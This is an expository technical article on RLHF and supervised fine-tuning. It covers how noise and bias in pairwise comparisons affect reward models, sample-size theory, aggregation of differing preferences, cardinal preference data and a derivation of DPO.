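# Noise and bias in RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning: pairwise comparisons and the reward model

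## How supervised fine-tuning and RLHF learn from people

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways to turn a language model that continues text into one that answers requests. Both start from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In SFT, people supply answers and the model learns to reproduce them. In RLHF, people pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to write answers that the second model scores highly.

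*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. The prompt is: "Do you know who the South African president is?" For SFT, a person writes an answer, such as "Yes, Cyril Ramaphosa, since February 2018", and training makes that answer more likely. For RLHF, a person reads two machine-written answers and chooses between them. One gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Ramaphosa as of the model's last update, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The person in PRISM preferred the second answer, which is sensible, since Zuma left office in 2018. But that answer is also longer and more cautious, and a single choice doesn't show whether the person preferred it for its accuracy, length or caution.

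The method is older than chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players by showing people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. They wanted to reach tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but can't demonstrate it, such as steering a many-jointed robot with an inhuman body. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, carried the idea over to a pretrained language model, GPT-2. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. Then Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to make InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows general instructions. Their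 pipeline has three stages: SFT, then a reward model fitted to comparisons, then reinforcement learning against that reward model. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a later method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.)

### Learning from demonstrations

The language model under training goes by the name *policy*. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$. A *demonstration* is an answer that a person has written or approved. SFT adjusts the policy to minimise

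$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

Here $D_{\text{demo}}$ is the collection of prompts with their demonstrations, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that collection, $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the demonstration's $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The quantity $-\log \pi$ is zero when the policy gives probability 1 to the token the person wrote, and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

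Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but on different text. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that trainers also leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers and not to predict questions. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage.

### Turning choices into scores

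A comparison supplies no text to imitate. It supplies a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and RLHF needs some rule that links such choices to a score. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

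The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

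The predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding five points to every answer's score changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can rank two answers without showing whether either is good. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting all scores so that the human demonstrations average zero.

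Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) ask whether a rule for games suits language in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*. A chess player meets many opponents, whereas most answers in a preference dataset are compared with very few others. Lambert calls the rule a useful approximation that often works well, and its users usually assume little more than that.

The *reward model* is the network that estimates $r$. Its builders usually start from the SFT model. In an ordinary language model, the bulk of the network turns the text so far into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B, by Liu and colleagues' count), and a final layer turns that list into a probability for each possible next token. The builders remove this final layer and attach a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the products. The output is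 a single score for the whole answer, typically read off at its last token. In Stiennon and colleagues' version the new layer starts with random weights. Training then adjusts the network to minimise

$$L_{\text{RM}}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{comp}}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $D_{\text{comp}}$ is the collection of comparisons. Suppose the reward model puts the preferred answer two points ahead. The loss for that pair is then 0.13. If it puts the preferred answer two points behind, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the order the person chose.

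People often rank more than two answers at once. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. The pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated, and the reward model overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into the dataset as if they were separate data. They instead trained the reward model on all the pairs from a ranking together.

### Training against the score

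The last stage can run without fresh human labels. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm is typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

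The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers to prompts from a collection $D$. The second is the *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers the policy writes. It is zero when the two policies agree. The trainers choose $\beta$, the weight on the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty on that answer is 0.23 points of reward.

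According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its output close to the sort of text the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic in tasks where the labelers judged only style.

### What counts as a direct label

People often contrast comparisons with "direct" labels, but the phrase covers at least three things, and the contrast with RLHF is different for each.

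SFT uses demonstrations, which people write. RLHF uses comparisons instead, in which people judge answers written by a model. Liu and colleagues argue that judging is often much easier than writing, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness don't reduce to one correct text. But every token of a demonstration is a target for the model, whereas a comparison between two bad answers doesn't show it a good one.

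People can also judge an existing answer by giving it a numerical rating, such as 1 to 5. Ratings can train a reward model too, and the reinforcement learning afterwards can be the same. A rating can record that both answers are poor, which a comparison can't. But one rater may give a 3 where another would give a 4. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Ziegler and colleagues chose comparisons because people in their early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, which lets one model learn from both ratings and comparisons.

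Some answers can be checked: the product of 17 and 24 is 408, whatever anyone prefers. For these tasks, trainers can fit a reward model to labels of "correct" and "incorrect", or they can drop the learned model and reward the policy according to the check itself, which is called a verifiable reward. Human preference is an indirect way to judge such answers, and a risky one if a fluent wrong answer reads better than a terse right one. Many other requests, such as one for a letter of condolence, have no such check, so it is much less clear when a preference is mistaken. Ziegler and colleagues say that their comparisons have no unambiguous ground truth, especially between similar outputs.

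### Noise and bias

*Noise* is error that varies from label to label and averages out with more data. Suppose answer A is better than answer B, and each person who compares them picks A with probability 0.7, with mistakes independent of one another. With ten labels, the majority favours B about one time in twenty. With a thousand, the share for A falls within a few percentage points of 70%, and the majority is practically certain to be right.

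Now suppose that B is longer, that people tend to mistake length for thoroughness, and that each person therefore picks B with probability 0.6. With ten labels, A still gets a majority by chance about one time in six. With a thousand labels, B almost certainly gets the majority, even though it is the worse answer. This is *bias*, an error that goes in the same direction each time and that more data does not remove. A reward model fitted to these thousand labels would score B about 0.4 points higher than A.

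Whether an annotator's preference adds noise or bias to the pooled labels depends on the other annotators. One annotator's preference for long answers biases that annotator's labels, but if another has an equally strong preference for short ones, the two roughly cancel and leave only noise in the pool. A preference that nearly all annotators share doesn't cancel, so it biases the pooled labels.

Noise can also distort the scores in a way that more data doesn't fix, because the Bradley-Terry model fits a smaller gap between two answers when people disagree more about which is better. Say the true gap is two points, so that attentive people pick the better answer 88% of the time, and one response in ten is a random click. The observed share drops to 84%, and the fitted gap drops to about 1.7 points even with unlimited data, though the better answer still scores higher. Christiano and colleagues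 corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, on the grounds that human error doesn't vanish even when one option is far better.

### Where error enters

RLHF offers error four places to enter.

1. *The person's choice.* People misread, tire, or lack the knowledge to judge, and they differ in taste even when they understand the task in the same way.
2. *The form of the question.* Instructions and format determine what a choice means. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives a clean case. The researchers had asked labelers of summaries only to ensure accuracy. The labelers preferred sentences copied whole from the source, and the model learned to copy. Nobody need have made a slip for this to happen.
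3. *The fitted reward model.* It has to extend a finite set of choices to answers that nobody compared, through a rule that may not describe how people choose.
4. *Optimisation against the reward model.* Training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, and that includes answers whose scores are too high. It also produces text unlike the text in the comparisons, where the scores are least trustworthy. Past some point the score may go on rising while true quality stops improving, which is *overoptimisation*. The KL penalty is one defence. Another is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some of their runs.

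SFT data can also contain noise and bias, because people write the demonstrations under instructions and may make mistakes or be given badly framed requests. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledges that InstructGPT's behaviour reflects the preferences of the labelers who supplied its demonstrations and rankings, and of the researchers who guided them. Unlike RLHF, SFT does not train a separate reward model or optimise against one.

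Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has its own problems, and Stiennon and colleagues list several. The SFT loss doesn't distinguish important errors from trivial ones. If the policy gives probability 0.1 to the token in the demonstration, the loss is 2.3 whether the token is a president's name or one of several synonyms for "also". The loss also pulls the policy towards every demonstration, including careless ones. And during training each token follows text that a person wrote, but in use each token follows text that the model wrote, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike any in the demonstrations.

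RLHF inherits these errors because its policy starts as the SFT model. The KL penalty then discourages the policy from moving away from that model, even where the model is wrong. The fair comparison is therefore between SFT alone and SFT followed by two further stages, which may correct some of SFT's errors and add others.

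## Theory: what a pairwise comparison reveals and how many are needed

A pairwise comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration supplies a target for every token. The number of comparisons needed depends on what the reward model has to get right. It can take very few to find out which of two answers is better and hundreds to find out how much better, and some facts about people's preferences can't be learned from any number of comparisons.

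Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note that it can differ from prompt to prompt, because people normally compare answers to the same prompt. A reward model could add five points to every answer about tax law and none to the answers about cooking, and it would fit the data equally well. This doesn't affect the policy, which only chooses among answers to one prompt. But it means the scores can't show whether the policy is worse at tax law than at cooking. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, also require a chain of comparisons to connect all the answers. If people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, the gap between A and C could be anything.

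### The information in one comparison

Let $\Delta$ be the true gap between two answers' scores and $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ the chance that a person picks the first. Write $z = 1$ if the person picks it and $z = 0$ if not. The log-likelihood of the choice is

$$\ell(\Delta) = z \log p + (1-z)\log(1-p).$$

The slope of $\sigma$ at $\Delta$ is $p(1-p)$, which makes the slope of $\ell$ simply $z - p$. The variance of that slope is the Fisher information, the standard measure of how tightly one observation pins down an unknown quantity:

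$$I(\Delta) = \mathrm{Var}(z - p) = p(1-p).$$

The information from independent comparisons adds up, so after $n$ of them the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. A standard error of 0.2 therefore takes $n = 25/\big(p(1-p)\big)$ comparisons. The last column of the table instead gives the number needed for the majority to pick the better answer 95% of the time.

| Chance that the better answer wins | True gap | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.2 | Comparisons for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
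| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 100 | neither answer is better |
| 55% | 0.2 | 101 | about 270 |
| 73% | 1 | 127 | 11 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 526 | 1 |

The last two columns run in opposite directions. When one answer nearly always wins, a single comparison usually settles the order, but almost every further comparison comes out the same way, and only the rare dissents help distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 5. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that estimating the probability itself to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 97 labels of the same pair at even odds and only 35 at 90%. Those 35 labels still leave the gap poorly determined, because 10 points either side of 90% runs from 80%, a gap of 1.4, to 100%, an infinite gap.

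The yes-or-no format is only part of the reason so many comparisons are needed. The Bradley-Terry rule follows if each answer makes an impression equal to its score plus random noise, the person picks the answer with the stronger impression, and the difference between the two noises has a logistic distribution. That distribution has a variance of $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29. If people could report both impressions as numbers, on a common scale and without any new error, averaging the reported differences would give a standard error of 0.2 after $3.29/0.04 \approx 82$ pairs of ratings, whatever the gap between the scores. The yes-or-no format therefore adds little to the number of comparisons needed for close pairs (100 instead of 82) and a lot for lopsided ones (526 instead of 82).

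Assuming that ratings add no error favours ratings, though. Their advantage on close pairs would disappear if the standard deviation of their noise were 10% higher, and their advantage on the 95% pairs would disappear if it were about two and a half times as high. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran both formats on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and found less noise per judgement in comparisons across a variety of tasks. Shah and colleagues (2015) prove that the error shrinks at the same rate in both formats, apart from constant factors. The better format therefore depends on the noise in each judgement, not on the number of items or judgements.

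### Learning from answers that meet once

These counts assume that many people compare the same two answers. In a typical preference dataset, $N$ answers form $N/2$ pairs, so each answer is compared with only one other. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard with 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, or over 26,000 per model. Estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, so $N/2$ is too few.

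Reward models avoid this problem by scoring features that many answers share. In the simplest case to analyse, only the final layer is trained and the rest of the network stays fixed, so that $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is the network's list of $d$ numbers for the answer and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ weights. Liu and colleagues note that fitting $\theta$ is then an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. There are $d$ unknowns, however many answers the dataset contains.

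Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the error rate for this case. Let $v_i$ be the difference in features between the two answers in the $i$-th pair, and let $\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i v_i^\top$. If the pairs vary in every direction, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

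$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta - \theta^\star)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat\theta - \theta^\star)} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}},$$

where $\theta^\star$ holds the true weights and $C$ is a constant. The left side has a plain meaning: it is the root-mean-square error of the predicted score gaps, over the pairs that people compared. The factor $\gamma$ is $p(1-p)$ again, this time for a gap as large as the highest score the model allows, so the guarantee weakens as the possible scores spread out. Four times as many comparisons halve the error, and twice as many features need about twice as many comparisons.

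The theorem does not specify $C$, but by standard large-sample theory the mean squared error is about $4d/n$ when all the pairs are close. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, a root-mean-square error of 0.2 would take about 410,000 comparisons, or 100 per feature. HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has about 160,000. If reward models do well with fewer comparisons, it is probably because the differences that matter lie along far fewer than 4,096 directions. Zhu and colleagues also expect the features of meaningful text to lie in a low-dimensional region. Their theorem is also a simplification because builders usually retrain the whole network, not just its last layer.

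A small average error over the compared pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the policy may want to write answers unlike any of them. Zhu and colleagues bound the policy's shortfall, meaning the average true score it gives up relative to the best policy, by the error above multiplied by a coverage factor:

$$\Big\| \Sigma^{-1/2}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\phi(x, y^\star(x)) - v\big] \Big\|.$$

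Here $y^\star(x)$ is the best answer to prompt $x$, and $v$ is a reference point, such as the features of a common kind of answer. The factor is large when the best answers differ from ordinary ones in a way that the compared pairs rarely do. Suppose the best answers cite a source, but only 1% of the pairs compare an answer that cites a source with one that doesn't. The factor along that direction is then 10, compared with 1 if every pair differed in this way, and making up for the difference takes 100 times as many comparisons.

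This bound holds for a cautious policy, which rates each option by the lowest value that is plausible given the data. It doesn't hold for a greedy policy, which picks the answer with the highest fitted score. If scores are uncapped, an answer that wins its only comparison gets an infinitely high score. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 points on average, however many comparisons people make, while the cautious policy's loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. They see the KL penalty as a practical substitute for this caution. Demonstrations supply coverage directly because a person writes a good answer into the data, which is an argument for doing SFT first.

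### Rankings and the choice of pairs

The $K(K-1)/2$ pairs from a ranking of $K$ answers are correlated because some of them follow from others. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so the third pair adds no information. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine carry at most 18.5 bits in total.

The usual model of rankings is Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry. The person picks the best of the $K$ answers with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then the best of those left, and so on. Under this model, if the nine answers are about equally good, a full ranking gives as much information about score gaps as about 12 independent comparisons. Ranking still takes less reading, because the person reads nine answers instead of the 24 in 12 separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues compare fitting such data with the probability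 of the whole ranking against splitting the ranking into pairs and treating them as independent, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. Both methods reach the true weights with enough data, but using the whole ranking is more precise in large samples.

Which answers people compare also matters. A long chain is a poor design because if people compare each of nine answers only with its neighbour, the estimated gap between the two ends adds up the errors of eight links. For a reward model with features, Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for the pair whose difference in features is least covered by earlier comparisons.

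There is less agreement on whether to prefer close pairs. Sun and colleagues derive a bound for neural reward models with $p(1-p)$ in the denominator, and conclude that people should compare answers of similar quality. Lin and colleagues recommend the opposite, because each pair normally gets one label and the loss therefore treats a 55% preference as a certainty. This distortion is smallest when the preference is nearly certain. They used a first reward model to estimate the gap in each HH-RLHF pair, and had GPT-4 relabel 512 of the pairs twelve times. Among the 20% of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 was unanimous more than half the time and agreed with the original label in 83% of cases. Among the 20% with the smallest gaps, it was unanimous less than 40% of the time. Lin and colleagues then kept only the pairs with large gaps and got better policies, as judged by GPT-4. They also report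 higher "calibrated accuracy", but this metric is computed from the reward model's own score gaps, so it can rise when the model becomes more confident without being right more often.

The disagreement is partly about the goal. Close pairs are the most informative about the size of gaps, provided that people's errors follow the Bradley-Terry rule, while clear pairs give more correct labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), the longer version of their paper, reports that 67% of labels are correct when the spread of true scores among a prompt's answers is about as large as the annotators' noise scale, and 84% when the variance of the scores is ten times larger. It proposes widening the spread by having people compare answers to different prompts.

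### When people want different things

Everything so far assumes that each answer has one true score and that people's choices scatter around it. Suppose instead that answer A is worth 1 point more than answer B to 60% of people and 5 points less to the other 40%. On average A is worse by 1.4 points, since $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 5 = -1.4$. If each person picks the answer they like better, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$ points above B, however many comparisons people make.

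SFT has a milder form of the same problem. If each of these people wrote a demonstration giving the answer they like, the policy with the lowest loss would write A 60% of the time, whereas a policy trained by RLHF with a weak KL penalty would almost always write A.

The example depends on people choosing without error. If each person instead follows the Bradley-Terry rule with their own gap, the first group picks A 73% of the time and the second picks it less than 1% of the time. A then wins 44% of all comparisons, so the order is right, although the fitted gap of 0.24 is far smaller than the average gap of 1.4. Random error helps here because people with a weak preference choose against it more often than people with a strong one. But if the noise is half as large, A wins 53% of comparisons and the order is wrong again.

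Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what a reward model learns in general from such a mixture. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice and that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the person is. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible answers, define

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b),$$

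the average chance that a randomly chosen person prefers $a$ to each answer in the set. This is the Borda count, a voting rule from eighteenth-century France. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers exactly by their Borda counts, given unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from the whole set, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

The Borda count can differ from a majority vote as well as from average welfare. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But everyone prefers B to C, so B wins 70% of its comparisons while A wins 60%, and the reward model ranks B first. An option like A that beats every other head-to-head is called a *Condorcet winner*, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists passing over such an option among the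 known failures of RLHF's implicit voting rule. One can defend choosing B, since nobody ranks it last. But A would come first if C weren't in the dataset, and it is harder to defend a result that depends on which weak answers the developers happened to include. People can also gain by lying about their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the 60% pretend to prefer C to B, B's share falls to 40% and A wins.

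Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by their average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer (plus a mild technical condition). Ordinary mistakes and scattered differences in taste may come close to meeting these conditions. Their example of a failure is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the low-income minority. The conditions fail here because the deviations are concentrated on one kind of answer. A better algorithm can't fix this in general, because any deterministic method that sees only people's error-free choices will get the average ranking wrong for some population,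 even with unlimited data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged helpfulness in one part of the data and harmlessness in the other. They gave each reward model pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52% of cases, a model trained on the harmlessness labels did so in 4%, and a model trained on both did so in 25%. The researchers then had a reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the low end of the range. That cut the figure to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The pooled data therefore contained signs of the conflict between the two sets of labels, which a single score per answer had averaged away.

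Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much value pooling can lose when each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model. Each person values every answer between 0 and 1, and picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 with probability $\sigma(b)$, so a larger $b$ means fewer slips. They take the best achievable average value, divide it by the average value a method reaches with unlimited comparisons, and look for the population where this ratio is worst. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below

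$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}.$$

At $b = 1$ this is 1.08, a small loss. At $b = 5$, where people rarely make mistakes on a clear choice, it is 2.5, so in the worst case a population gets only about 40% of the value it could have had. Nash learning from human feedback, a method that seeks a mix of answers no other mix can beat in a head-to-head vote, achieves a worst case of roughly $b/2$. The worst case for RLHF is at least about twice that when the policy is unconstrained, and it can grow exponentially in $b$ when a KL limit keeps the policy near its starting point. These figures are worst cases over all possible populations, and the loss for an ordinary population may be much smaller.

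### Asking how much better

An obvious remedy is to ask people how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Economists call such data *cardinal*, and data that give only an order *ordinal*. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that RLHF needs cardinal data even if there is only one person to please. For example, two language models might differ on two prompts, with the first model correcting dangerous medical advice on one and the second fixing a spelling mistake on the other. One developer cares more about the medical advice and another cares more about the spelling, but both give the same two labels because they agree on which answer is better for each prompt. Any algorithm that uses only those labels must therefore pick the same model for both developers, which will be the wrong choice for one of them.

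The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often people agree. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone will pick both the correct spelling and the safe advice, so the two gaps look equally large. With only one label per pair, there is also no frequency to observe.

Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 judgements of how much money an annotator would pay to replace one answer with the other. Annotators reported that these took 6–10% longer than a plain choice. Whitfill and Slocum then compared a variant of DPO trained on the amounts with ordinary DPO, which trains on choices. The cleanest test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which model they preferred as a whole. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. In a full-sized training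 run on the real data, the two methods gave the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Training on amounts did better when cases were weighted by the stated amounts (56.7% against 52.8%), while ordinary DPO did better on matters of style. This is to be expected, since training on amounts gives more weight to large gaps. But the gain is modest, and the weights come from the same kind of judgement that the method trained on.

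Measuring preferences in money doesn't settle disagreements between people either. A student who needs a Pell Grant may care a great deal about hearing of it but be able to offer very little. Whitfill and Slocum rescale each annotator's amounts to a common spread, which reduces the influence of wealth but also erases any real difference in how much people care overall. Their theory avoids the problem by counting only the developer's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that averaging preference strengths can also be dangerous, since it gives the most weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

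### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue for a weaker requirement. A reward model is used to pick out good answers, they say, so it only needs to put answers in the right order, and any increasing transformation of the true score will do. This is correct for best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because such a transformation doesn't change which answer scores highest.

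It is not correct for training with a KL penalty. Chen and colleagues give the policy that maximises that objective:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A shift in all of a prompt's scores cancels out, but the size of the gaps does not. Take the medical and spelling prompts, with true gaps of 5 and 0.1, and suppose the reward model gives both a gap of 3 because people were almost unanimous on both. With $\beta = 1$ and even starting odds, the true scores call for the safe medical answer 99.3% of the time and the correct spelling 52.5% of the time. The fitted scores give about 95% for each. Every pair is in the right order, and the policy still gives dangerous advice seven times as often as it should. A smaller $\beta$ moves both figures towards 100%, where order is all that matters, but it also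 weakens the protection against answers that the reward model overrates.

The argument also assumes that a correct order exists. Sun and colleagues assume that each answer has one true score and that annotators' errors come from the same distribution everywhere, which is close to the favorable case described by Siththaranjan and colleagues. Sun and colleagues' experiments, more than 12,000 runs, used existing reward models in place of human annotators and judged the results by best-of-$n$. They therefore cover conditions in which getting the order right is enough, but not a population like the one split 60 to 40. In that population, if people choose without error, best-of-$n$ keeps A over B whenever it draws both, and each time people are on average 1.4 points worse off than they would be with B.

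## Theory: what a separate reward model loses and gains

RLHF turns comparisons into a reward model and then turns the reward model into a policy. Either step can lose information about what people prefer, and neither can add any. This follows from the *data processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory. Let $P$ stand for people's preferences, $D$ for the comparisons, $\hat r$ for the reward model and $\hat\pi$ for the policy. The reward model depends on $P$ only through $D$, and the policy depends on $P$ only through $\hat r$, so

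$$I(P;\hat\pi)\;\le\; I(P;\hat r)\;\le\; I(P;D).$$

Here the mutual information $I(P;D)$ measures how much knowing $D$ reduces uncertainty about $P$, beyond what the starting model already contains. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use this inequality to ask why the extra stage should help at all. Answers the policy generates during reinforcement learning can't add information about preferences, because their scores come from a reward model trained on the existing comparisons.

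A reward model can lose information contained in the comparisons. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 60 to 40, and compare each pair equally often. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are then all equal, so they don't capture the cycle.

But the inequality only compares fitting a reward model first with training the policy directly on the same comparisons. It does not show that comparisons carry less information than demonstrations. An SFT policy can't hold more information than its demonstrations either, and RLHF normally uses both kinds of data, because its policy starts as the SFT model. The inequality also doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. For example, the printed digits of a Sudoku already determine the solution, but each additional digit makes the puzzle easier to solve.

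### Training on comparisons directly

DPO is the standard way to skip the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it from the RLHF objective itself. For a single prompt, that objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Let $\pi_r(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, which is Chen and colleagues' formula for the best policy, with $Z$ as the normalising factor. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

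$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

Substituting this for $r(y)$ in the objective cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy.

The next step is to read the formula for $r(y)$ backwards. Any policy $\pi$ is the best policy for some reward, namely $\beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ plus a constant. This is the policy's *implicit reward*. Computing $Z$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopelessly expensive, but the Bradley-Terry rule uses only the difference between two scores, and $\beta\log Z$ appears in both. It cancels. Putting the implicit reward into the ordinary reward-model loss gives a loss that depends only on how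 far training has shifted the odds between the two answers (with the prompt again left out):

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)\,/\,\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

For example, suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit gap is $0.1\times\ln 4\approx 0.14$, which predicts that people choose the preferred answer 53% of the time. Predicting 73% requires a gap of 1, so training would have to increase the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

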